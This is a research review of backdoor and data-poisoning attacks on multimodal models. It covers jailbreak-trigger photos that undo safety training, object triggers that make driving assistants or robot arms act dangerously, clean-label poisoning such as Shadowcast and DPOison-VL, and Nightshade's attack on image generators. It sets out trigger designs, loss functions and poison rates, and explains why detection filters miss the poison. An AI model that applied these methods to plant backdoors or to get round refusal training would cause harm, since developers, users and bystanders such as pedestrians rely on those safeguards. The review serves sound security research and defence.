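The success rates for TrojVLM, VLOOD and FreqDoor count exact appearances of a fixed text, so they aren't directly comparable with those for Phantasia and the programmable backdoor, which count outputs that are similar enough to a target that varies.

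Only the programmable backdoor works by poisoned data alone, but an attacker who controls only the data may also be able to produce the other behaviours. TrojVLM and Phantasia succeeded almost as often without their special losses, so their success came mostly from training on suitable pairs. VL-Trojan, which Yuan and colleagues describe as a data-poisoning attack on instruction tuning with optimised image and text triggers, also relies on what the model learns from its training examples. VLOOD is a partial exception, because its phrase appeared in ordinary captions without the extra losses.

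A data-only attacker would find it harder to match the share of poisoned examples, which was 40% or 50% in four of the six attacks. An attacker could reach that share in a dataset they upload, but not in a web crawl. VLOOD succeeded with as few as 1,000 poisoned examples, but it trained on them alongside an equal number of clean ones. In an instruction set the size of LLaVA's, 1,000 examples would make up about 0.6%, and VLOOD's experiments didn't test whether the backdoor would still work at that share.

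These poisons would also be fairly easy to find in public data, since their texts contain an out-of-place phrase, a wrong word, or a description of something else. The evidence therefore points to a real risk for developers who fine-tune on small datasets from strangers without reading them. There is much less evidence of risk for an assistant whose developer takes a few hundred thousand examples from many sources.

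## Can an image trigger switch off safety training or cause a harmful action?

The backdoors described so far change what an assistant writes about a picture. Others make an assistant answer requests it learned to refuse in safety training, such as requests for help with a crime. Researchers have also put backdoors into models that suggest driving decisions or move robot arms, where a wrong output can make the car or arm move incorrectly.

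### A photo that works like a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input, often a passage of text shared online, that gets a model to drop its refusals. In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) took a dataset of captioned images and replaced the captions of some ordinary photos with the same jailbreak text. A model fine-tuned on this dataset learns to caption those photos with the jailbreak.

The attacker later uploads one of the photos and asks for a description. The assistant responds with the jailbreak text, which stays in the conversation when the attacker sends the harmful request. The text can then weaken the model's refusals, much as it could if the attacker had typed it. Other photos don't produce the text, so the assistant should refuse as usual. The poisoned pairs contain no harmful question or answer, and the trigger is the unaltered photo.

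Tao and colleagues assume an attacker who can only upload image-text pairs to a shared instruction dataset. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on 9,198 images, of which they poisoned 92, 9, 5 or 1. The 92 images are 1% of the dataset, though the paper labels them as 0.01%. They tried two jailbreak texts and used ChatGPT and Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text, to judge whether the answers were harmful. The table gives ChatGPT's figure first and Llama Guard's second.

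| Poisoned images | First jailbreak text | Second jailbreak text |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 83.5% / 44.6% | 28.1% / 23.0% |
| 9 | 61.4% / 60.0% | 0% / 0% |
| 5 | 62.5% / 68.0% | 8.3% / 4.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% / 80.0% | 0% / 0% |
| None, user types the jailbreak text | 48.6% / 39.6% | 69.2% / 68.5% |
| None, user sends only the request | 21.6% / 0.9% | 21.6% / 0.9% |

The claim that drew attention to this paper, that one image is enough, rests on very little data. Nearly all the percentages for poisoned models are consistent with a test of five requests per poisoned photo, so the 60% and 80% for a single image are probably three and four answers out of five. With a single image, the attack also worked with only one of the two texts. The result for 92 images is based on far more answers, but the two judges disagree on it by almost 40 points.

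The attack depends on the two-step conversation. When the attacker sent the photo and the harmful request together, the success rates with 92 images fell to 20.3% and 0.4%. The attack was also less successful on other models. With nine poisoned images, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA complied at most 27.3% of the time. Qwen-VL-Chat complied up to 30.1% of the time with 1% poison, compared with 11.3% for requests sent without an attack. Tao and colleagues suggest that Qwen's format, which marks who is speaking, may help the model tell a user's instructions from its own words.

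### Filtering and later clean training

A caption that tells the reader to play a role is an obvious dirty-label poison to anyone who reads it, but detecting it automatically is harder. Tao and colleagues used CLIP to measure the similarity between each image and its text, and 78% of the poisoned pairs passed a common threshold of 0.3. However, these pairs differed from those in the main experiment because they included the photo's true caption after the jailbreak text. Training on pairs in this form gave success rates of only 17.1% and 3.7%. Putting the true caption first raised the rates to 48.6% and 22.0%. The filter result therefore doesn't show that the strongest version of the attack would get through.

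They also point out that if a detector catches each poisoned pair with a probability of 99% and the attacker plants 100, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. This matters only if one surviving image is enough for the attack to work, which is the least certain of their results.

To test how later training affects the attack, Tao and colleagues took the model trained on 92 poisoned images and fine-tuned it on 10,000 clean instruction examples. The attack's success rate with the first text fell from 83.5% to 20.3%, about the rate at which the original LLaVA answered the same requests without an attack. The success rate with the second text rose from 28.1% to 39.6%. They suspect that instruction tuning made the model more willing to answer in general. If so, part of the 39.6% is unrelated to the photo, and measuring how much would require testing the same requests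 with ordinary photos.

### Newer assistants and safety training

*BackdoorVLM* tested backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, using LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen2.5-VL, both with about 7 billion parameters. The poisoned examples contained harmful requests, so the model could learn directly to comply when the trigger was present. The poison rate was about 1%, or roughly 200 of 20,000 examples. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests.

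| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5, with trigger | LLaVA-1.5, without | Qwen2.5-VL, with trigger | Qwen2.5-VL, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned model | – | 35.6% | – | 7.5% |
| One whole image | 99.7% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Faint blended image | 95.4% | 0% | 69.0% | 5.6% |
| Small patch | 32.3% | 26.1% | 37.2% | 15.4% |
| Words in the request | 99.7–99.9% | 0% | 99.7–100% | 0–1.1% |

Without the trigger, the model with the whole-image backdoor refused every harmful request, while the unpoisoned LLaVA complied with more than a third of them. A buyer who ran an ordinary safety test would rate the backdoored model as safer.

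The small patch had almost no effect at this rate. At a 5% rate, it succeeded at least 97% of the time on LLaVA, even when the researchers fine-tuned only the image encoder. They also tested poison that combined an image trigger with a text trigger. The models learned to respond to the text trigger but largely not to the image trigger, which on its own bypassed refusals at most 3.6% of the time.

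The benchmark didn't test defences. The best evidence on whether safety training removes such backdoors comes from language models with text triggers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* that a defence cut the success rate of an earlier backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B from 97.1% to 14.4%. They also reran several published backdoors, including the one from Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which had reported that hidden behaviour could survive safety training. All failed against either renewed safety training or a more specialised defence.

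Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on refusals disrupts the older backdoors because the model's behaviour with the trigger differs sharply from its normal refusals. Their own attack makes the two behaviours more alike. They report that it succeeded 93.9% of the time on average across eight models of up to 70 billion parameters, and that the backdoor survived all seven defences they tried. They note that they have shown a correlation, not a cause. The attacker must also control training, and nobody has shown that a few poisoned images could produce a backdoor as durable.

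### Everyday objects and driving assistants

Some driving systems use a vision-language assistant to decide what to do, then pass its answer to conventional software that controls the car. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents BadVLMDriver, an attack on such systems in which the attacker supplies the assistant and controls its training. When a chosen object, such as a red balloon, is in view, the assistant recommends accelerating or braking suddenly.

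Placing balloons in thousands of street scenes would be slow, so an image-editing model added the objects to 3,000 frames from nuScenes, a dataset recorded by cars. A language model rewrote the assistant's normal advice to recommend the dangerous action. Each poisoned example had a clean twin with the same scene, no object and the normal answer. When trained without these twins, the assistant gave the dangerous advice in at least 96% of ordinary scenes.

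On 1,000 held-out frames, again with objects edited in, LLaVA-1.5 gave the attacker's advice 58% to 90% of the time, depending on the object and the action. It did so at most 3.7% of the time on frames without an object. Ni and colleagues then tried real photographs, some their own and some found online. The assistant recommended accelerating in 92% of 100 photos of people holding balloons. There were only 25 photos each of traffic cones and footballs, and one of the reported rates is 65%, which isn't a possible share of 25, so the smaller samples deserve little weight.

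The trigger was therefore a physical object, but no car drove during the test. The photos show that real objects can trigger a backdoor trained on edited pictures. The test didn't cover how the control software would handle advice to accelerate towards a pedestrian.

Fine-tuning on 3,000 clean frames from the cars' rear cameras cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero for the one trigger tested, a football. Ni and colleagues call this defense infeasible for companies that rely on outside models, because it takes about as much effort as tuning a clean model. That may be true for a small company, but 3,000 examples is a modest number for anyone using a model to drive a car.

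### Robot arms

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements directly. For a typical arm, each output is seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. *BadVLA* (2025) plants a backdoor in these models by training them in two stages. The first changes only the part that processes the inputs, with this loss:

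$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\rVert_2^2-\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert f_\theta(T(x_i,\delta))-f_\theta(x_i)\rVert_2^2$$

f_θ gives the features of input x_i, f_ref is the original model, T adds the trigger δ, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps clean features where they were, and the second pushes triggered features away from them. In the second stage, the attacker freezes f_θ and trains the rest of the model on clean data only. The rest of the model is never trained on triggered features, so when a red mug appears, the arm starts normally and gradually drifts off course.

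The attack therefore makes the robot fail, without choosing what it does instead. Its success rate compares the poisoned model with the original:

$$ASR=\min\left(1,\left(1-\frac{S_t}{\hat S_t}\right)\frac{S_c}{\hat S_c}\right)$$

S_t and S_c are the shares of tasks the poisoned model completes with and without the trigger, and the hats mark the original model. In one set of tasks, the original completed 96.7% in both cases, while the poisoned model completed 95.0% without the trigger and none with it. The formula gives 95.0/96.7, or 98.2%. The average for each of three triggers was 96% to 98%, all in simulation. After further fine-tuning on other tasks, the average was still above 90%.

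Ordinary data poisoning scored zero in the same comparison, but only because the poisoned robot couldn't do its tasks even without the trigger. That baseline paired the trigger with random movements, so its failure is weak evidence about what a careful attacker could do by poisoning data alone. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, had much more success with poisoned demonstrations alone. In 4% of the demonstrations, they added an object to the scene and a phrase to the instruction, and replaced the recorded movements with those of a different task. In simulation, three models carried out the attacker's whole sequence in 58.4% of triggered trials on average.

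They also tested the attack on a real Franka Emika arm, with a blue cube as the trigger. The arm was supposed to put a cup on a plate. With the trigger, it instead picked up a piece of fried chicken and put it in the bin or on the plate, as the attacker had chosen, in 50% of trials. It completed its ordinary tasks only 60% of the time, so it was unreliable even without the trigger. TabVLA, an earlier backdoor that makes the gripper open, worked in 20% of real trials, compared with about 94% in simulation for the same model. The team ran *BadVLA* only in simulation.

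Attackers may need less poisoned data than this. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) optimises the texture, position and size of a 3D trigger object. With 1% of the data poisoned, it reports an average success rate of 78.2% at making four models follow a chosen path in the same simulated tasks.

### When is a planted trigger worth the trouble?

Someone who wants an assistant to answer a harmful request can usually attack the model after it has been trained. *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (2025) notes that most prompt-based jailbreaks need only the ability to send queries, while most backdoor attacks need access to the model's parameters. *Align is not Enough* (2025) describes an image and a text suffix that together bypass the safety training of several multimodal models without changing their training data.

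Tao and colleagues' own experiment supports this. They tested only harmful requests that at least one ordinary attack had already got an unpoisoned model to answer. On the larger LLaVA, typing the first jailbreak text worked 85.7% of the time, while the poisoned photo worked 27.3%. An attacker who could type to the model gained nothing from the poison there. The photo might still get past a filter that scans users' messages for jailbreak text, but the assistant then writes the same text in its reply, where a filter on outputs could catch it.

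Backdoors become more useful to attackers as models get better at resisting jailbreaks, because an attacker can plant the weakness before the model's defenders test it. One person can also plant a backdoor for others to use. But a trigger that lifts refusals does nothing until someone makes a harmful request, so the victim is usually a third party rather than the person using the assistant.

Cars and robots are different because the user wants the machine to work properly, and the attacker may have no way to type anything into it but can leave an object where its camera will see it. A model that was never poisoned is vulnerable to such objects too. Li and colleagues printed a patch computed to disrupt a real robot arm and placed it in the scene, and the arm failed 42.5% of its tasks. The backdoored arm failed 40% of the time without a trigger, so if the unpoisoned arm failed nearly that often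 without the patch, the patch added little.

In simulation, the success of attacks on finished models depended heavily on the target. Under the best attack on each model, OpenVLA, an early open model, froze in nearly every trial, but π0-fast, a newer one, froze only about 60% of the time. *BadVLA*'s backdoor almost always made π0-fast fail. Li and colleagues also argue that a backdoor, unlike an altered input, can teach a robot a new sequence of actions.

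An ordinary object draws less suspicion as a trigger than a printed patch, but the attacker can't control where else it appears. If a red balloon makes a car accelerate, the buyer may discover the backdoor during routine test drives. A rarer object would be less likely to expose the backdoor by accident, but the attacker would have to bring it to the scene.

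## How can poisoned pairs that look correct mislead an assistant without a trigger?

Targeted poisoning can make an assistant wrong about a whole subject, such as burgers or one politician, for anyone who uploads an ordinary photo of it. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) does this with image-text pairs whose text accurately describes the picture. The attacker controls only data and adds the pairs to the visual instruction tuning set.

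### True captions on altered photos

Suppose the attacker wants an assistant to call junk food healthy. Each poisoned pair starts as a photo of a salad and a text that praises the salad as healthy. The attacker then changes the photo's pixels very slightly, until the assistant's image encoder gives the photo nearly the same features as a photo of a burger. A person still sees a salad with a matching text.

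The language model receives only the encoder's features, which now resemble a burger's, and a text about vitamins and fibre. A pair that looks clean-label to a person is therefore dirty-label to the language model, which learns to respond to burger features with praise for healthy food. When a user later uploads an unaltered photo of a burger, the encoder produces similar features and the model responds with the same praise.

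To make the poisoned image x_p, the attacker solves this problem:

$$\min_{x_p}\lVert F(x_p)-F(x_A)\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x_p-x_B\rVert_\infty\le\frac{8}{255}$$

F is the image encoder, x_A is the burger photo and x_B is the original salad photo. The attacker alters the salad photo to bring its features as close as possible to the burger's, without changing any colour value by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. A value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If features had only two numbers, with the burger at (1, 0) and the original salad at (0, 1), the two photos would be 1.41 apart. A poisoned salad at (0.9, 0.1) would be 0.14 from the burger.

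The attacker can do this within the limit because a picture of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and the attacker chooses the direction of every change. At each step, the attacker computes whether raising or lowering each value would bring the features closer, moves it that way by a fraction of a level, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Xu and colleagues took 2,000 steps per image. This averaged 86 seconds on one workstation graphics card, so 50 images would take a little over an hour.

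The attacker also has to adapt the texts, because a plain description of a nutritious meal may never mention health, and the pair would then teach the model little about it. Xu and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe each photo and GPT-3.5 rewrite the description to stress the chosen idea. The attacker therefore needs to control the text as well as the image. *CBV* criticizes Shadowcast for being unable to poison existing pairs by changing their images alone. A photographer whose captions someone else writes would have a much harder time using Shadowcast.

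### What fifty pairs did

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, with its image encoder frozen, on 3,500 detailed image descriptions previously used to instruction-tune MiniGPT-4. Two of their four tasks aim to make the assistant mislabel what it sees, identifying Donald Trump as Joe Biden or a car's check-engine light as its low-fuel light. The other two, which they call persuasion attacks, change a narrative: the assistant should describe junk food as healthy and nutritious, or say that playing video games is good for children's physical health. Each task had 200 test photos that were not used to make the poison.

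With 30 poisoned pairs, both label attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time. With 50 pairs, or 1.4% of the training data, the assistant identified Trump as Biden in over 95% of answers and misread the engine light in over 80%. An answer counted as a success only if it named the attacker's label and left out the true one. The poisoned models scored about the same as a clean one on VizWiz and GQA, two general tests of answering questions about images. Attacks on MiniGPT-v2 with 50 pairs succeeded more than 50% of the time.

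These are high rates for so few examples, although the choice of tasks may have helped. Two men in suits, or two orange symbols on a dashboard, probably start close together in the encoder's features, and *MP-Nav* found in 2025 that choosing similar concepts makes Shadowcast stronger. Xu and colleagues didn't test a pair as different as a dog and a teapot. Each attack also covered one pair of concepts, so making the assistant wrong about ten subjects would presumably take ten sets of poison.

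The 2026 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* calls the resulting behaviour persistent. Xu and colleagues tested their models directly after the poisoned fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the behaviour would persist after later training on clean data.

### Does the persuasion attack persuade?

For the two narrative tasks, GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer supported the attacker's claim. Both attacks worked, but in the video-game task, LLaVA fine-tuned on clean data already described gaming as good for physical health for about half the test photos. Only the increase above that rate is due to the poison.

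The published answers also suggest that the poisoned assistant often misdescribes the picture. Asked whether a burger and fries were healthy, it said yes and listed tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. For another burger, it praised the broccoli and the lean protein. One would expect such answers if the poisoning had linked burger features to texts about salads. These errors are less insidious than an argument that burgers are good for you, because the user can usually see that there is no broccoli. One of the video-game answers is more worrying, because the assistant correctly recognised the game and argued that playing improves reflexes and coordination.

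Xu and colleagues recruited 11 people to rate answers from a clean model and from models poisoned with 50 and 100 pairs. The raters' verdicts on whether an answer supported the attacker's claim matched GPT-3.5's 99% of the time, over 270 answers per task. The raters found the poisoned models' answers coherent and mostly relevant to the picture. Relevance dropped slightly for junk food, which is consistent with the models describing vegetables that weren't in the picture. But Xu and colleagues told the raters to ignore whether the health claims were true and to judge coherence without looking at the picture. The ratings show that the answers were fluent, but nobody measured whether they changed anyone's mind.

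### Other encoders, cropping and compression

The poisoned salad resembles a burger only to the encoder that the attacker used, or to one that responds similarly. To test the attack with the wrong encoder, Xu and colleagues made poison with InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 and used it against LLaVA-1.5. The attack was less successful overall, but its success rate rose with the number of poisoned pairs in every case except the junk-food task with MiniGPT-v2.

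Developers also often process images before training. Random resizing and cropping didn't stop any of the four attacks, and the attacks worked better when the attacker had applied the same processing while making the poison. JPEG compression left three of the four working. It probably weakens the poison because the perturbations are largely fine detail, which JPEG discards, as *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) explains for poison aimed at image generators. In most cases, the attacks regained some of their lost strength when the attacker simulated JPEG while making the poison.

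A privacy tool provides a rough check on how durable these perturbations are. *DP^2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) alters people's photos within the same 8/255 limit to stop an assistant fine-tuned on them from learning to recognise the person. It pushes each photo's features away from their original position instead of towards another concept. With every photo altered, LLaVA-1.5 identified the person in 2.1% of tests, compared with 94.0% for unaltered photos. Most of the effect remained after strong JPEG compression before training, which raised the rate to 24.4%, and after cleaning the photos with a diffusion model, which raised it to 28.2%.

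### Does it work on larger datasets and newer assistants?

The weakest part of Xu and colleagues' evidence is the small size of their training set, 3,500 pairs. Fifty poisoned examples are about 1.4% of that set, but the same share of LLaVA's original instruction set would be more than 2,200 examples, and their experiments don't show whether 50 would still be enough there. Their clean set contained general image descriptions, so it probably had few correct examples of Trump or of dashboard lights to compete with the poison. Miao and colleagues' results suggest that such competition matters, because when they altered 80% of a person's photos and left the rest clean, the assistant still identified the person about half the time.

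Later work has often kept the small test bed. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (August 2026) still poisoned the same 3,500 pairs. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) attacked assistants that learned from 200,000 examples, but its aim was to make them reveal private text from their training data. The attacker made 100 poisoned examples for each of 100 targets, which raised the rate of successful extraction from 1–7% to 98%. If all the poison went in together, it made up about 5% of the data. A data-only attack can therefore work on a fairly large fine-tuning set, but this study didn't test pairs with true captions.

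Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, come closer to extending Shadowcast. They poison preference tuning, a later stage in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. The usual method, direct preference optimisation, minimises this loss:

$$L=-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid I,x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid I,x)}$$

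For image I and question x, π_θ is the probability the model gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the model before tuning. The better answer is y⁺ and the worse one is y⁻. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the better answer and less likely to give the worse one.

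A poisoned example might show a blue car and ask its colour, with "blue" as the better answer and "red" as the worse. The answers are ranked correctly, and only the image's pixels have been changed, by at most 8 levels. After tuning on enough of these examples, the model calls red cars blue.

Jian and Yang don't try to give the blue car a red car's features. They work backwards from the effect on the model's weights. They first compute g_t, the gradient of the model's preference for "red" over "blue" on photos of real red cars. Moving the weights against g_t weakens that preference. They then adjust the pixels of the blue car so that g_p, the gradient of the training loss on the poisoned example, points the same way:

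$$\Gamma=\frac{\langle g_t,g_p\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert_2\,\lVert g_p\rVert_2}$$

Γ is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Ordinary training moves the weights against g_p, so with a high Γ every training step on the blue car also makes the model less likely to call a red car red. To compute Γ, the attacker needs the full weights of the starting model, which can be downloaded if the model is open, whereas Shadowcast needs only the image encoder.

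They tested the attack on Qwen3-VL-2B with a clean set of 12,283 preference pairs, 3.5 times as many examples as Xu and colleagues had. The table compares the attack with a version of Shadowcast's feature matching and with an attack that openly swaps the better and worse answers. The poison rates are relative to the size of the clean set.

| Attacker's aim | Poison rate | Clean training | Feature matching | Jian and Yang | Swapped answers |
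|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call Trump Biden | 2% (about 246 pairs) | 0.0% | 12.5% | 79.8% | 83.8% |
| Call red cars blue | 5% (about 614 pairs) | 0.5% | 1.8% | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| Call red traffic lights green | 2% (about 246 pairs) | 1.0% | 2.2% | 98.0% | 98.5% |

Invisible changes to the images worked about as well as plainly false preferences. Feature matching did very badly, even on the Trump task, which used Xu and colleagues' own photos. The model, the type of tuning and the amount of clean data all differ from the original experiment, so this result doesn't show that Shadowcast fails on newer assistants. Jian and Yang give no figure for how closely the features matched, so the matching may have failed on Qwen's encoder. They suggest that feature matching is too coarse when the model learns from whole answers instead of labels.

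The junk-food attack also carried over to several models. At a 2% poisoning rate, Jian and Yang's method succeeded 97.0% of the time on Qwen3-VL-2B, 87.0% on the 8-billion-parameter version and 48.5% on InternVL3.5-8B.

The method depends heavily on knowing the victim's model. Images made for Qwen3-VL-2B had success rates of 12.5% to 59.0% against three other models. On the car task, the larger Qwen model gave the wrong colour 15.0% of the time with these images, compared with 86.0% with images made for it at a 5% poison rate. The identity attack also met an obstacle unrelated to security, because the InternVL models often refuse to identify people in photos.

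### What would give the poison away?

Inspecting the pairs doesn't reveal the poisoning, because the text is true and the altered photo still shows what it describes. The structural similarity between Jian and Yang's altered images and the originals was 0.87 to 0.90, where 1 means identical. Someone comparing both versions side by side might see faint grain, but a reviewer has only the altered image.

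Software that compares image and text can miss the poison for the same reason. If it uses a different encoder from the one the attacker targeted, it probably also represents the photo as a salad. Jian and Yang made poison for Qwen and tested three filters that use CLIP encoders to find images with unusual features. When each filter discarded the 10% of images it rated most suspicious, the best caught 12.9% of the poison, compared with 10% for random discarding, and the other two caught less than 1%.

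A developer might do better with the assistant's own encoder. In a Shadowcast pair, that encoder gives the photo features like a burger's while the text describes a salad, and CLIP has a text encoder that could measure the mismatch. Xu and colleagues tested no defences, so this check is untried on their poison. It also might not catch Jian and Yang's poison, which doesn't need to resemble the target. A developer could also compress each photo lightly and measure how far its features move, since features produced by a tuned perturbation should change more than those of a real salad photo. An attacker who simulates compression while making the poison would weaken that check.

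An ordinary search for near-duplicate photos might find Jian and Yang's poison. For the car task, they drew about 614 poisoned pairs from at most 232 photos, and their method computes a separate perturbation for each pair, so the data should contain many almost identical photos.

Developers could also clean every image without first identifying the poisoned ones. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) rebuilds images from a limited set of learned codes, and reports cutting the poison's success rate to at most 1.64% with clean accuracy of 91% to 95%. Those results are for classification, and an assistant that has to read small print may lose more accuracy. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) attacks a system that looks up images when answering. Cleaning the images with a diffusion model cut the success rate of clean-label poison by about 65 percentage points, but it also lowered the system's accuracy from 82% to 70% when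 there was no attack. Cleaning 335,135 images took about 23 hours on four high-end GPUs.

Poisoning without a trigger is easier to detect than a backdoor in one respect, because the error appears on ordinary photos. Anyone who shows the poisoned assistant a few photos of burgers will find it, if they think to test that subject. General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning in either study. A developer could instead run the model on the same broad collection of photos before and after fine-tuning, and look for subjects on which its answers changed more than the training data can explain.

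## How can poisoned images corrupt one concept in an image generator?

Poisoned pairs can teach a text-to-image model the wrong meaning of an ordinary word, so that a user who types "dog" gets a picture of a cat. The attack needs no trigger and, as in Shadowcast, the poisoned photos can carry true captions. In *Nightshade*, the best-known version, Shan, Ding and colleagues at the University of Chicago (2023) report that fewer than 100 altered pictures could control what Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), then the newest Stable Diffusion model, drew for one word. The team wanted to help artists, and later released the method as a free tool for those who don't want developers to train on their work.

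### Why a hundred pictures can matter among millions

Earlier poisoning attacks typically needed close to 20% of the training set. In LAION-Aesthetic, a selection of LAION's more attractive images that developers used to train Stable Diffusion, that would be 120 million of 600 million image-caption pairs. Shan and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to corrupt a single word can ignore almost all of these pairs. They found that about 0.1% of the captions, or 600,000, mention "dog", and that over 92% of concepts each appear in under 0.04%, or fewer than 240,000. They call this rarity of individual concepts "concept sparsity".

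The network uses a caption through cross-attention, so it learns what "dog" means mostly from captions that contain the word. Even a hundred million captioned bus photos would do almost nothing to correct a corrupted concept of dogs. The attacker therefore has to outweigh only the clean pairs about dogs. Counting the captions that contain "dog" slightly understates the number of those pairs, because captions about puppies and spaniels also affect what the model draws for "dog".

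Poisoned images compete with even fewer clean ones when a developer updates a finished model, which usually means training it further on a much smaller set of new pairs. If 100,000 new pairs mention dogs as often as LAION-Aesthetic does, only about 100 of them show a real dog. But the model keeps what it learned earlier, so the attacker has to overwrite its existing concept of "dog".

### Mismatched pairs

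The simplest attack pairs pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Shan and colleagues tested it on four open models. They trained one, a latent diffusion model, from scratch on pairs from Conceptual Captions. They continued training the other three (Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd) from their released weights on new data. Their main text gives 100,000 clean pairs for this continued training, but their appendix gives 50,000.

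The simple attack needed 500 to 1,000 poisoned pairs for one concept. Among 100,000 new pairs, that is 0.5% to 1%, far above the 0.0001% at which Carlini and Terzis made CLIP misclassify a single photo. The poisoned pairs would also outnumber the clean dog pairs by five or ten to one, so it isn't surprising that the attack works.

A developer can repair these dirty-label pairs without looking for them. Many developers now replace the original captions with ones written by a vision-language assistant, which would describe the cat as a cat.

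### How Nightshade chooses and alters its pictures

Nightshade needs fewer poisoned samples and hides the mismatch between image and caption. The attacker starts with ordinary captioned photos of dogs and ranks the captions by how close their embeddings are to that of the word "dog". A caption about a family picnic with a dog ranks low, which is useful because the model would spread what it learns from that pair over the family, the food and the lawn. The attacker then picks at random from the top captions, so that a defender who repeats the ranking can't tell exactly which ones the attack used.

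Next, the attacker needs cat pictures to imitate. Photos of real cats differ in pose, light and background, so each would pull the word "dog" in a slightly different direction. If three photos pull with equal strength at −60°, 0° and 60°, their average pull is only two-thirds as strong as it would be if all three pulled in the same direction. Nightshade therefore uses cat pictures from an image generator, which resemble each other more and show what a model has already learned as a typical cat.

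The attacker then alters each dog photo x by a small change δ:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x_a)\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\,x)\le p$$

Here x_a is the generated cat picture, and F is the part of the image generator that compresses a picture into its latent representation. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two pictures look to a person, and p is the largest LPIPS difference the attacker allows. This limit applies to the picture as a whole, whereas Shadowcast limits the change to each colour value.

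The altered photo still looks like a dog to a person, but its latent representation is close to a cat's. Since the network trains only on latent representations, pairing this photo with a caption about a dog trains it to recover a cat-like representation from that caption.

Training can't make the model resistant to the alteration, because developers keep the encoder, the part that compresses images, fixed. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* that all Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 models use the same encoder. A picture altered to poison one of these models should therefore also affect the others, which helps an artist who doesn't know who will download it.

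With fewer than 100 of these samples, Nightshade controlled SDXL's output for the chosen word. Among 100,000 new training pairs, that would be roughly one poisoned pair for each clean pair about dogs. The attack needs far fewer samples than one using plain mismatched pairs, but the experiment doesn't show that 100 pictures could outweigh the 600,000 dog captions in all of LAION-Aesthetic.

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 20,000 image-text pairs, 200 of which were poisoned to make the model associate "bird" with chandeliers. They mapped which parts of a generated picture the model linked to the word "bird". The map showed the outline of a bird in a clean model and a chandelier in the poisoned one. A third model, poisoned to associate "fish" with bicycles, still drew birds correctly.

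### Spread to related words

Poison aimed at one word also affects words with similar meanings. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog", prompts for a puppy, a husky or a wolf also produced wrong images, and poison aimed at "fantasy art" distorted pictures of dragons. The text encoder gives related words similar embeddings, so what the network learns to draw for one carries over to the others. A user therefore can't avoid the damage by choosing a synonym. This spread may be a drawback for an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed, because it gives the developer more chances to find the error.

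Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, tried to make a model respond to a harmless request, such as one for a photo of a cat, with a hateful meme. For each of four known memes, they collected similar pictures from the message board 4chan, gave them captions about cats or dogs, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on them. The attack worked with twenty pictures in every case, and with five in some.

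Those numbers aren't comparable with Nightshade's, because Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who controls training. In their basic attack, they fine-tuned the model only on poisoned pairs, with no correctly captioned cat photos to counteract the memes.

The memes also appeared for prompts the attacker hadn't targeted, more often when those prompts were close in meaning to the poisoned one. Wu and colleagues reduced the spread by also training the model on correct pictures for a similar concept. For one meme, this cut the increase in FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ from real photos, by 82% compared with the basic attack. Another variant needs fewer poisoned pictures but limits the attacker's choice of prompt.

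A safety filter on the output may not help much. Wu and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion's own filter rated one of these memes safe. A classifier that is over 90% accurate on unsafe pictures in general identified only 44% of hateful memes correctly. An attacker can also target a particular community by choosing a prompt its members are likely to type. Other users and the company running the service might then see nothing wrong for a long time.

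### When many words go wrong together

A single Nightshade attack doesn't affect unrelated words, but many attacks together can ruin the whole model. Shan and colleagues found that after separate attacks on about 250 concepts, an existing model they had trained further stopped producing sensible pictures, even for words that nobody had attacked. A model they trained from scratch failed in the same way after attacks on 500 concepts.

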